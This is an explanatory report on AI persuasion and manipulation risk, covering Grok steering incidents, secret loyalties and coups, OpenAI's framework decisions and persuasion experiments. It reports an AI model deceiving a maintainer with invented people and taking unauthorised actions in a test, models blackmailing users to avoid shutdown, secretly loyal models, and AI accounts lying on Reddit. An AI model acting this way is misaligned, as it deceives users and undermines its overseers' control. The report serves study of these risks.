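Mor Naaman, who worked on both writing-assistant studies, called deliberately built-in bias "a very plausible scenario", according to Scientific American. The clearest real cases involve xAI's Grok, which also answers questions publicly on X. In February 2025, users got Grok to reveal an instruction to ignore sources saying that Donald Trump or Elon Musk, xAI's founder, spread misinformation. xAI blamed an employee and removed the instruction.

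Velez and colleagues recount that in May, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about unrelated subjects, including baseball and sinus treatments. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) quotes Grok telling users that it was "instructed by my creators" to accept the genocide as real. xAI said that someone had changed the system prompt without authorisation, and the company began publishing Grok's prompts.

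In July, Grok posted antisemitic messages and praised Hitler after xAI had told it not to worry about offending people. xAI apologised and blamed an update that had made Grok echo extremist posts. Days later, users noticed that the new Grok 4 searched for Musk's opinions before answering questions on divisive subjects such as the war in Gaza. xAI said that nobody had told it to do this, and that the model had inferred that, as xAI's product, it should find out what the company or Musk thought. In November, Grok rated Musk fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, which Musk blamed on users' prompts.

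Users caught all of these quickly because the answers were so strange. The cases matter more for how little it took to change a major assistant. Either one employee could alter its answers without approval, as xAI says, or the owner or a manager ordered the change, and outsiders have only the company's word for which it was. Outsiders also can't tell from these cases how often someone has steered an assistant more carefully, since a subtle change would be much less likely to make the news.

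### What governments require of models

China openly requires models to follow a political line. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, require services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values" and not to produce content that incites people to subvert state power. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must undergo a security assessment and register their algorithms.

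To pass the tests in a 2024 Chinese technical standard, a model must refuse at least 95% of the questions on one list and no more than 5% of those on another, which covers subjects such as China's political system and history. A developer therefore can't pass simply by making its model avoid politics, because the model has to give acceptable answers. Training a model to do this can affect its answers wherever it is run. In 2025, people who ran DeepSeek's R1 on their own computers outside China found that it still gave the Chinese government's position on subjects such as Taiwan.

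The Chinese rules are public, but a user sees only the answer, with no sign of how a rule has shaped it. A government could also pressure a company by stating its wishes privately.

A US executive order of July 2025 told federal agencies to buy only language models that meet its principles of "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality". The order doesn't cover what the public uses, but someone in government has to decide what counts as neutral. Policy Gradients' *Conflict of Interest* points out that the executive branch has good reason to look for models that secretly favour their developers or a foreign state, but no such reason to look for models that favour the executive itself. According to Policy Gradients, every institution now in a position to evaluate frontier models belongs to the executive branch, and developers depend on that branch commercially.

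### Secret loyalties and concentrated power

Steering would do the most damage if it helped someone seize power or keep it. In 2025 Tom Davidson and colleagues at Forethought, a research organisation, argued that AI could make coups easier. People who seize power have usually needed many others, including soldiers and officials, to carry out their orders. If AI systems could do that work, a small group that controlled them would need far fewer people to cooperate.

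Davidson describes three ways this might happen. AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader or secretly loyal to someone, or a small group could have sole access to the most capable systems. The Cognitive Revolution podcast episode *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* puts the likelihood at about 10% over the next 30 years. That is a judgement about events with no precedent, so there is little data to check it against.

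Secret loyalty is the closest of the three to hidden steering. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a 2026 position paper, defines a secretly loyal model as one that advances a particular actor's interests without operators, auditors or users knowing. It gives the example of a deployed model that consulted one individual's views before answering political questions, a description that fits Grok 4. In *Secretly Loyal AIs*, Banerjee lists, as one possible harm, distorting public information in favour of the person a model is loyal to.

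Suppose a president postpones an election, and millions of people ask their assistants whether this is legal. An assistant loyal to the president could reply that the courts are still considering it and that tomorrow's march has no permit. Reporters checking the story might get the same answer. Keeping enough people at home for three days might be sufficient, even if no one's convictions changed. We can infer little about this case from the experiments on basic income, because here people would raise the subject themselves, want an answer at once and have few settled facts to compare it with.

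But most of the danger in the coup argument comes from AI systems acting directly rather than persuading people. A secretly loyal military drone, for example, could help a coup without convincing anybody. The 10% estimate therefore doesn't measure the risk from slanted answers alone, because they would be one part of a larger plan.

### Models that persuade without instructions

The concern that a model might manipulate people on its own initiative dates back to at least 2021, when the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes argued that persuasion is unusually easy to train. A company can learn within minutes whether a conversation changed someone's mind, but may need an expert to judge whether an explanation was correct. If it trains on customers' reactions, it could produce a persuasive model without anyone intending to. An assistant that was reliable on everyday matters would also earn trust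 on questions its users couldn't check. Barnes thought this threat was perhaps a tenth the size of more standard failures to align AI, but still worth working on.

Chang, Ho and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Persuasion*, tested part of this idea on a small downloadable model, Qwen2.5-7B. They fine-tuned it on about 1,000 arguments about harmless subjects, after removing the deceptive ones, and ran the Attempt to Persuade Eval without its instruction to persuade. The model argued for the theory on 59% of conspiracy topics, up from 23% before fine-tuning. On seriously harmful topics, the share rose from zero to 4%. Fine-tuning on examples of an evil character raised the share for harmful topics to 82%. Strengthening internal activity patterns linked to such traits, without retraining the model, had no reliable effect.

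A company that trained an assistant to sell shoes could therefore make it more inclined to argue for other things. But this looks more like a habit of arguing than an aim, since the model didn't promote a cause of its own across subjects. The test also counted attempts to persuade without measuring whether they would change anyone's mind.

In the most striking case outside a simulation, AISI's *Incident Report* describes how Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to persuade a software maintainer to accept malicious code. The model invented several people to put pressure on the maintainer. It also sent other people messages and files to try to get them to run malicious code. AISI found 19 unauthorised actions in ten of 122 test runs with several models, and Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

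AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards. In some runs, a faulty prompt made the task appear impossible to solve within the rules. AISI is also unsure how far the model thought it was in a fictional test. Even so, a model chose to deceive without anyone suggesting it. But it did so to get code approved or run for the task AISI had set, which is very different from an assistant steering the public for its own purposes.

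Such a model might get more from persuading its developer's staff than from persuading the public. *Manipulation Attacks by Misaligned AI* (Dassanayake, Demetroudi and colleagues, 2025) analyses this risk because people are often the weakest part of a security system. The model could also use coercion. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier experimental scenarios in which models blackmailed a user to avoid a shutdown.

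### Rivals, leaks and audits

Sceptics doubt that anyone could steer a popular assistant for long without getting caught. Rivals would publicise its odd answers, employees would talk to reporters, and auditors could ask it the same questions every week. Velez and colleagues partly agree. They think independent audits could detect when an assistant's answers to the same prompts become more political, because hidden persuasion has to appear in what it says.

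Grok's history supports the sceptics where the steering is crude. But a bias introduced by fine-tuning leaves no written instruction for users to extract, and the assistant in the data-centre example makes no false claims that a rival could expose. Auditors also need to know what an unbiased answer looks like. In Fisher's experiment, even the neutral model moved both Democrats and Republicans to the left on some topics. Auditors can avoid some of this difficulty by comparing an assistant's answers with its earlier ones, although answers can also change because developers update their models for innocent reasons.

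Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, found that black-box tests mostly missed a deliberately narrow loyalty they had planted in small models, while checks on the training data caught it. Steering meant to swing a national vote would have to appear in far more conversations, which would give auditors more to find. The hardest steering to detect will therefore tend to influence the fewest people. The sceptics are probably right about a slow campaign in a country with a free press and several competing assistants. Their argument is weaker for steering that is limited to a few decisive days, when an audit could come too late, or aimed at a handful of officials.

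Competition also does little to prevent steering when one government sets the rules for every assistant in the country. Exposing the steering may not help either, since China publishes its requirements and enforces them anyway.

Outside auditors could catch more if companies gave them more access. *Secretly Loyal AIs* notes that a loyalty may stay hidden because evaluators can't get the information they need. Companies could show independent auditors their training data and a permanent record of every change to the system prompt, and require a second person to approve each change. If xAI's account of the May 2025 incident is true, requiring a second approval might have prevented it. That requirement would not stop an owner who can fire anyone who refuses, so auditors would need a legal right to see the records and publish what they find. If the government is doing the steering, they would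 also need protection from it.

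## The case that persuasion does not belong among catastrophic risks

Someone can take fraud, propaganda and manipulative companions seriously and still think that persuasion doesn't belong beside biological weapons on a developer's list of catastrophic risks. OpenAI takes this view, largely because of how it defines such a risk. Several researchers and forecasters have doubts because models seem to have had little influence on the world so far, even though they persuade people very well in experiments. The two arguments are independent. A model could swing an election and still not meet OpenAI's definition, and even if today's models have no influence, a later one could meet it.

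### Persuasion in OpenAI's first framework

The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (2023) made persuasion one of four categories of risk, alongside cyber attacks, autonomous models, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The company reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a campaigner's conversation with a single voter, was rare because it took so much human effort, but that a model could produce anything up to its own level of skill for almost nothing. OpenAI therefore graded models by the kind of human persuasion they could reproduce cheaply.

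A model at the low level was about as persuasive as a poor article, and OpenAI expected it to make no difference because poor articles are everywhere. A medium model was as persuasive as a typical opinion piece or a conversation with an ordinary person, which would give campaigns, marketers and scammers a large and very cheap workforce. A high model would match a "country-wide change agent" and have dramatic effects on elections. A critical model could get almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI could release a model only if safeguards kept it at medium or below, though the company described these thresholds as speculative.

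The high level would have been hard to test. Someone who changes a whole country usually has a party, an office or a television audience as well as persuasive skill, and a conversation with a volunteer tests only that skill.

### The five criteria

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), dropped persuasion and tracked only biological and chemical weapons, cyber attacks and AI that improves itself. In the accompanying announcement, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI said it would instead deal with persuasion through its rules for how its models behave, limits on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. It added that many of the problems need society-wide solutions, such as standards and laws for showing where content came from.

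OpenAI now tracks a capability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria. The company said persuasion doesn't fit the criteria but didn't specify which ones it fails, so the last column of this table is inferred from OpenAI's definitions and the evidence on persuasion.

| Criterion | What it requires | Does persuasion meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A causal route from the capability to severe harm | Yes, for example through vaccine refusal in an epidemic |
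| Measurable | Tests that closely track the potential for that harm | Doubtful, since tests of a model can't measure an attacker's reach |
| Severe | A plausible scenario with thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Only in extreme scenarios |
| Net new | An outcome that the same actor could not achieve at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021 | Probably, because conversation has become so cheap |
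| Instantaneous or irremediable | Harm that people feel at once, or that no feasible remedy could prevent | Usually not |

OpenAI's explanation refers to its definition of severe harm, which sets a very high bar. In the vaccine example, the developer treated 50 extra deaths as severe. If "thousands" of deaths means at least 2,000, the hostile government would need two million extra refusals. If each conversation raised the chance of refusal by three percentage points, its accounts would have to talk to about 67 million people. A tampered assistant might reach that many, but a network of fake accounts almost certainly would not. Fraud also falls short, since all the losses reported to the FBI in 2025 came to about $21 billion.

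The definition also counts only deaths, grave injuries and economic losses. A stolen election that caused none of these would not qualify, however long the winner stayed in power. In 2023 OpenAI cited the effect on elections as its reason for the high level. Persuasion now fails the severity test partly because the company chose measures that leave out political harm, which is what many people fear most from persuasion.

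A more sympathetic reason is that persuasion is hard to measure. In *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025), an AI safety researcher from outside OpenAI said it seemed reasonable to handle malicious persuasion through terms of service, because developers struggle to test for it before release and the risk is more amorphous than a cyber attack or a biological weapon. But this can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI keeps a second list, called Research Categories, for capabilities that might contribute to severe harm but need more study before anyone can measure them rigorously. Persuasion isn't on that list, although nuclear weapons are, partly because much of the relevant information is classified.

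OpenAI kept parts of the old category. Its 2023 persuasion tests covered deception and social engineering, which means tricking people into giving away access or information. Both are now in the Research Categories, which treat deception as a way for a model to undermine its safeguards and social engineering as a step in an attack that a model carries out by itself. OpenAI is therefore still studying models that deceive people for their own purposes, but the framework does not cover people who use a model to persuade the public.

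### The 2026 revisions

OpenAI's risk policies covered manipulation again from May 2026, when the company published a separate Frontier Governance Framework (OpenAI, 2026). The new framework includes harmful manipulation because OpenAI wrote it to meet legal requirements, including the European Code of Practice. OpenAI said that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for managing the most serious risks. So regulators have got OpenAI to assess manipulation, but OpenAI has not agreed that manipulation could be catastrophic.

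In August OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI's statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), gives two reasons for urgency. Its models had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and its forthcoming Astra model seemed to be reaching the critical threshold for cyber attacks. The changes concern monitoring, alignment and security. The statement doesn't mention persuasion, and it refers to deception only as something a misaligned model might do. Two weeks later, OpenAI was still applying the existing framework in *Path to Astra*. Nothing in the announcement suggests that persuasion will return to the framework, though the rewrite gives OpenAI an opportunity to reconsider.

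### Strong results in experiments, weak effects elsewhere

The researchers and forecasters who doubt AI's present influence accept the experimental evidence that leading models can change people's opinions in conversation, sometimes more successfully than professional persuaders. They disagree about why this ability hasn't had more effect.

In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026), who studies the social effects of AI at Oxford, calls persuasiveness the "easy" part. He thinks getting someone's attention is harder, and changing a view they already hold is harder still. He expects these bottlenecks to limit AI persuasion for the foreseeable future, for good purposes as well as bad ones. A health service trying to persuade smokers to quit would face the same difficulties as a propagandist.

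Simon uses "persuasion" to mean giving people reasons they can inspect and reject, and he distinguishes it from manipulation. His reassurance therefore applies better to political argument than to a romance scam, where the scammer already has the victim's attention.

Tadepalli (2026, *Where is all the AI persuasion?*) looked for effects of AI persuasion in the American midterm elections of November 2026. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans spent about 90% of that and did very badly. Tadepalli argues that if the advertising had worked, there should have been a late swing towards the Republicans that the polls partly missed. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races. A few campaigns also used chatbots to canvass voters by text message. One reported that 1.7% of the voters it targeted replied, and that 10–20% of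 those who replied stayed engaged for an hour or more.

The advertisements are weak evidence about chatbots, because an advertisement made with AI still can't hold a conversation. The text messages are closer to what the experiments measured. If the chatbot had won over one in ten of the people who replied, which would be an impressive result, the campaign would have gained fewer than two votes for every thousand people it contacted. Polls that were wrong by four points could not have detected that, so Tadepalli's polling evidence can rule out only a very large effect. The reply rate supports his case much better, because it shows how few people will talk to a campaign's chatbot.

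Tadepalli also notes that none of the five foreign influence operations in OpenAI's first report scored above 2 on the six-point Breakout Scale. That evidence was out of date when he used it, because a month earlier OpenAI had given Dark Clark a 5 and the Bogus Bylines articles a 4. But those successes depended on a forged email and on editors' existing readers, so neither weakens his conclusion much.

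His explanation is that the experiments make persuasion unusually easy. Volunteers have agreed to pay attention, probably don't hold their views very strongly, and trust the model by default. A real canvasser has only moments to get someone's attention. Tadepalli limits his claim to political and social media persuasion, and sets aside cases such as an AI that controls a platform's recommendations.

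### Linch's four tiers

The most detailed estimate comes from Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, written for Forethought. Linch uses a rough scale with four tiers:

| Tier | Example |
|---|---|
| Median human | An ordinary person |
| Median professional, at their own job | A salesperson making a sale |
| Peak human | Bill Clinton talking politics in person, or Zhou Enlai at diplomacy |
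| Genuinely superhuman | Clearly better than the peak tier in several important respects |

Linch places current models somewhere between the median human and the median professional at persuasion. His later essay, *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), gives a separate estimate for experiments, which puts the models between professionals and the human peak.

The estimates differ because Linch defines persuasion broadly. He includes winning attention, building relationships, leading movements and inventing religions. An experiment with one short text conversation tests little of this. He also finds the experiments contrived. In the one where a model raised far more for charity than professional fundraisers did, the donations were fractions of a pound.

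So he gives more weight to his overall impression of the world, where AI persuasion seems less common and less effective than professional-level skill would imply. He also says that software engineers took up AI very quickly once it could do much of their work, but people in jobs that depend on persuasion seem to use it about as much as other office workers do.

An impression like this can include only influence that somebody noticed. The comparison with software is better evidence, but it isn't decisive. A programmer can run code and see whether it works, while a sales manager may need months to find out whether a chatbot is losing customers. OpenAI's restrictions on political campaigning may also have kept some campaigns from trying its models.

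Linch also gives evidence against his own position. Ethics boards forbid much of what an attacker would do, so experiments may underestimate how persuasive models can be. He cites a covert study in which researchers from Zurich had GPT-4o post on ChangeMyView, the Reddit forum. The study's accounts seem to have ranked at about the 98th percentile of the forum's users at changing minds, whereas OpenAI's test, with paid raters, had put the model at about the 78th. The accounts lied freely, and one posed as a rape victim. Linch thinks this makes the study more realistic, because anyone using AI for catastrophic ends would lie too.

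The three writers disagree partly because they define persuasive skill differently. Simon and Tadepalli treat getting attention as an obstacle that even a skilled persuader faces, while Linch counts it as part of the skill and so rates the models' skill lower. They differ more seriously about the future. Simon expects the bottlenecks to last. Linch thinks models are reasonably likely to exceed the best human persuaders before long, and that this ability would be central to many of the earliest ways AI could take over. Even without a takeover, he fears it could spread false beliefs or lock in people's preferences before they had thought them through. Tadepalli treats persuasion as a test of whether AI's success at tasks with checkable answers carries over to tasks that are hard to score, and he thinks that so far it hasn't.

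Linch is therefore sceptical only about the present. He ranks superhuman persuasion among the most important dangers of AI, so citing his October estimate in support of OpenAI's decision without mentioning this would give an incomplete account of his view.

### Harm that its victims would defend

The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attacked OpenAI's decision as soon as the company published it. His *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* concludes that only the last criterion, instantaneous or irremediable harm, could technically justify the exclusion. He thinks that criterion makes some sense, since people have less need to prepare for a harm they can deal with after it starts. But he argues that OpenAI applied it as if persuasion would always stay mundane and reversible. People persuaded by a model may resist attempts to reverse the effect. A model at the old critical level could presumably also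 convince people that it wasn't at that level.

Mowshowitz probably underrates severity as a reason, because OpenAI's explanation mentions it directly. His point about reversibility is stronger. Corrections worked in the conspiracy experiments by Costello and colleagues, but those participants had no reason to avoid being corrected, and members of political movements or cults often do. Some results of persuasion also outlast the belief that caused them, since a voter who regrets her referendum vote two years later can't take it back.

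Other critics told Goldman and Kahn that OpenAI had made a mistake. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, objected that models were becoming more persuasive. Courtney Radsch of the Brookings Institution said that persuasion could be "existentially dangerous" to individuals such as children, or to people in authoritarian states. That harm is real, but a framework that starts at thousands of casualties would cover it only if it happened on a huge scale. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried that companies might downgrade risks just as their models approached them. Her worry looks more reasonable now than in 2025. A model that outperforms professional canvassers, even if only in an experiment, would be hard to rate as medium on OpenAI's old scale, and medium was the highest rating at which OpenAI could release a model.

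*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* responds to the argument about attention. A sufficiently powerful AI would not need anyone to open a message from a stranger, because it could influence a person's allies, constituents and social media feed as well as the person, who might be unable to avoid it. This describes a future in which AI controls much of what people see, so it doesn't contradict Tadepalli's findings from the midterms. But it suggests that Simon's bottlenecks could weaken as people get more of their information from assistants.

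OpenAI has a fair case for not tracking persuasion alongside biological weapons today. But its case for leaving persuasion off the Research Categories is weak, because the company created that list for uncertain, hard-to-measure dangers that could become severe.

### How much the lack of evidence counts

The more likely people would be to notice the effects of mass persuasion, the more a lack of detected effects counts as evidence against the threat. Successful covert persuasion might leave no trace, since people who have changed their minds usually believe they did so for good reasons. But if we would be as likely to detect nothing after a successful campaign as after a failed one, no election result could ever be evidence against the threat.

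Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that AI persuasion is having a particular effect, and nobody finds any sign of it. If there are no false alarms,

chance that it is real = 0.5 × chance of missing it ÷ (0.5 × chance of missing it + 0.5)

Suppose the estimated chance that an effect has occurred is 50% before anyone looks for it, and no one then observes it. If people would miss the effect only one time in ten, such as a ten-point swing in a national vote, the estimate should fall to about 9%. If they would miss it nine times in ten, the estimate should fall only to about 47%.

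| If this were happening | People should see | So far |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots swinging national elections | Repeated late swings towards the side that uses them, largest where it uses them most | No sign in the 2026 midterms |
| Models outdoing professionals at work | Sales teams, charities and campaigns quickly moving money from staff to chatbots | Ordinary uptake, in Linch's judgement |
| Models making fraud much more profitable | Rising losses, and more victims with small savings | Losses are rising, but nobody knows how much of the rise is due to AI |
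| An owner subtly steering an assistant | Slanted answers in audits, and users of rival assistants drifting apart in their opinions | Crude cases involving Grok, and few audits that could find subtle ones |
| A model helping to recruit one attacker | Possibly nothing until the attack | Scattered cases with no clear effect from AI |

The lack of evidence is therefore a strong reason to doubt that chatbots already decide elections by large margins. It is a much weaker reason to doubt subtle steering, because few people are checking for it. It hardly applies to fraud, where the losses are visible and only their cause is in doubt. It also doesn't show what a much more persuasive model would do, and developers set capability thresholds so that they can act before the harm appears.

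Campaign spending may turn out to be the most informative sign of whether chatbots persuade voters, and the budgets of the 2028 presidential campaigns could be better evidence than the polls. A campaign can have a chatbot text one random group of voters, send leaflets to another, and survey both afterwards without publishing the results. If the chatbot won by several points, the campaign would have good reason to spend far more on chatbots next time, and its rivals would soon do the same.

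## Whether persuasion in experiments carries over to ordinary life

In 1959 the psychologist Carl Hovland tried to reconcile experiments, in which messages often changed people's attitudes, with surveys, in which they seldom seemed to. One difference is that an experimenter's audience can't easily walk away. People who rank AI threats now disagree about how well experimental results carry over to ordinary life. If a model that shifts volunteers' opinions by ten points would do the same to people at home, covert political persuasion belongs near the top of the list. If nine-tenths of the effect disappears outside the experiment, covert political persuasion ranks much lower, while fraud's ranking hardly changes.

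The strong experimental results are fairly new. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found no average difference in persuasiveness between models and people. But results varied a good deal between studies, some of the models were as old as GPT-3, and seven of the 12 comparisons used a single written message instead of a conversation. The search for studies ended in May 2025, so the average is now mainly useful as a record of how earlier models performed.

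### Contests with debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded. In the first three, each volunteer rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with either a model or a person, without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. Conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes. A comparison group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic.

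The researchers tried hard to find people who could win. They held a four-round tournament for 1,154 online workers and kept roughly the best tenth. They also recruited 56 competitive debaters, including four world champions, who had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the ten policies themselves and spent about eight paid hours researching them, with prizes of up to £1,000 for the most persuasive. Finally, the researchers recruited 19 canvassers from a British fundraising firm, who had a median experience of about 10,000 conversations.

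| Human persuaders | Shift they produced (points) | The models' lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

For the coaching, 43 of the debaters returned for two four-hour sessions with a tool that let them practise against the AI that had beaten them. The tool also showed them what the AI would have said at any point in their old conversations. They then made 54% more checkable claims per conversation, but their persuasiveness rose by only about one point, which could be due to chance.

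Slowing the AI down worked better. Its replies had averaged 294 words and taken less than a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of about 37. The advantage therefore seems to come mainly from how much material a model can produce.

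In a covert operation, an account posing as a farmer won't be believed for long if it answers every message with 300 words in under a second. To stay hidden, it has to write at something like human speed. It may then argue no better than a skilled person, though it would still cost far less. An assistant that openly admits to being an AI doesn't have to slow down.

The contests were also slightly unfair to the humans. The platform disabled pasting to keep out AI-written text and stopped people from typing while they waited for a reply. A real campaign team could paste in prepared answers.

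In the fourth experiment, volunteers could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The model competed against 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity. The canvassers increased the average donation by 6.6p and the model increased it by 21.3p, compared with an unrelated chat. The volunteers gave real money, but it came from a bonus they had only just received.

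### Agreeing with a petition and signing it

Signing a real petition is a little closer to political life. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model could get people to sign one, in two studies with 14,779 British adults. The model spent about seven minutes trying to persuade each person to sign one of eight petitions, on subjects from nuclear disarmament to animal welfare. The researchers counted a signature only if the person went to a separate website, entered their name and email address and submitted the form. Compared with a neutral chat, the model raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first study and 19.7 in the second.

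Versions of the model that changed opinions more did not reliably collect more signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across 15 conditions in the first study and 0.18 across eight strategies in the second, and neither was distinguishable from zero. Arguing from facts was among the best strategies for changing attitudes but the worst of the eight for getting signatures, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. A prompt that let the model mix all the strategies raised it by 23.7 points.

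In the petition experiment, opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing rose mostly among people who already had. Someone who wants a crowd outside a courthouse may therefore be able to find people who already agree and persuade them to turn up, without changing anyone's mind. A developer who tests only for changes of opinion could underestimate that threat. Google DeepMind's trials found smaller effects on behaviour, but their comparison group read one-sided cards, whereas the comparison group in the petition experiment had an unrelated chat.

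### Facts, accuracy and personal details

The best evidence on what makes a model persuasive comes from the AI Security Institute's three earlier experiments, with 76,977 people and 707 political issues. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. Instructing a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Instructing it to use moral appeals, or the patient questioning that some canvassers use, worked less well than the general instruction to be persuasive.

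Personal details added very little to the model's persuasiveness. Giving it a person's initial opinion and their reasons for it, and in some versions their age, gender and politics, added 0.43 points on average and never more than one. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, likewise found that customised messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. These results are fairly good evidence against the idea that a model can find the perfect political argument for each voter. They are much weaker evidence about fraud, where a scammer uses personal details to choose a victim and invent a plausible story. Neither team tested the use of private information such as a father's debts.

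Accuracy fell as persuasiveness increased. Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 claims and found that 81% were accurate. But when they told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to rely on information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. In the most persuasive combinations of model, training and prompt, about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

The false claims don't seem to have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to make things up, it became no more persuasive. A model pressed for 25 facts probably runs out of true ones. In the contests with experts, though, volunteers who heard a higher share of false claims were hardly any more likely to think their partner had lied. An attacker therefore gains little by lying about an ordinary policy, where true facts support both sides, but has little need to check its facts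 either.

A small model can produce much of this effect. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of several replies would persuade best, and used it to choose replies for Llama 3.1 8B, which anyone can download. This raised Llama's persuasive effect from about six points to nine, which matched or beat the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Refusals built into the largest commercial models won't stop someone who needs only an effect of that size.

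### Voters in three countries

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to shift than opinions about policies. Hause Lin and colleagues tested whether conversations with a language model could shift them (*Nature*, 2025). Cornell University's account of the work, Waldron's *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (2026), reports that more than 2,300 Americans chatted with a model promoting either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump two months before the 2024 election. The pro-Harris model moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump model moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. In experiments with 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles before their countries' 2025 elections, opposition voters moved about ten points.

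The largest shift in opinion was among about 500 people who discussed a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. By 2024, most Americans had spent nine years forming a view of Trump but had given little thought to psychedelics policy, so an attacker would probably have more success swaying voters on an obscure referendum than in a presidential race.

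### From volunteers to voters

In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections* (2018), Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 49 field experiments on real campaigns, including nine of their own. They concluded that the best estimate of the effect of campaign contact and advertising on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections is zero. They found effects in two rare cases. In the first, a candidate took unusually unpopular positions and campaigns spent heavily on finding persuadable voters. In the second, campaigns contacted voters long before election day and researchers measured the effect immediately, but it later faded.

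Professional canvassers moved volunteers' views by seven points in a text chat, but campaigns that sent canvassers door to door had almost no effect on voters' choices. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the volunteers discussed policies and the voters were choosing between candidates. Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that long doorstep conversations about a single issue have sometimes produced lasting changes in attitudes. Even so, a human persuader's result in a paid experiment is a poor guide to their effect on an election, and there is no obvious reason why a model's result would be a better one.

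Experiments differ from ordinary life in several ways. Volunteers are paid, they know they are in a study, and in Lin's experiments they knew that the AI would try to persuade them, as Nature Asia (2025) notes. They also hear only one side. Vargiu and Nai (2025) point out in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* that real political messages compete with many others and that people can avoid a source they dislike. Even in the contests with experts, each conversation had a single persuader, so the model never had to answer a debater talking to the same person. If two campaigns pay for chatbots, and one moves someone eight points while the other moves them seven points back, the first campaign gains only one point.

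Some evidence suggests that persuasion in experiments could carry over to ordinary life. In the AI Security Institute's earlier experiments, participants could collect their fee after two exchanges but stayed for seven on average. Many must therefore have found the conversation interesting. People may also trust an assistant they have used for a year more than an unfamiliar one in an experiment.

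### The covert experiment on Reddit

One group of researchers avoided paid volunteers by not telling anyone. Between November 2024 and March 2025, a team from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to comment on 1,061 posts on ChangeMyView. On this forum, people who change their minds award the commenter a "delta". *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's preliminary summary, reports these results:

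| Who wrote the comment | Share that earned a delta |
|---|---|
| Forum users | 3% |
| Model trained on the forum's successful comments | 9% |
| Model that saw only the post | 17% |
| Model that also guessed the author's age, gender, politics and so on | 18% |

The people on the forum were unpaid and didn't know they were in an experiment, so payment for their attention can't explain the result. Personal details again made little difference. But people who post on ChangeMyView are asking strangers to argue with them, which makes them an unusually willing audience. A delta is a public concession, and nobody checked whether the person still held the new view a week later. The researchers also didn't randomly assign any posts to human commenters, and the 3% covers all comments on the forum, including careless ones. They discarded more than half of the posts because these were later deleted,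 which could bias the result in either direction.

The experiment was also unethical. The researchers didn't ask the users or the moderators for consent, and the forum bans AI-written comments. Besides posing as a rape victim, their accounts posed as a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers replied that disclosure would have made the study impossible, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but called the risks minimal. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called it "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit made "formal legal demands",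 according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*.

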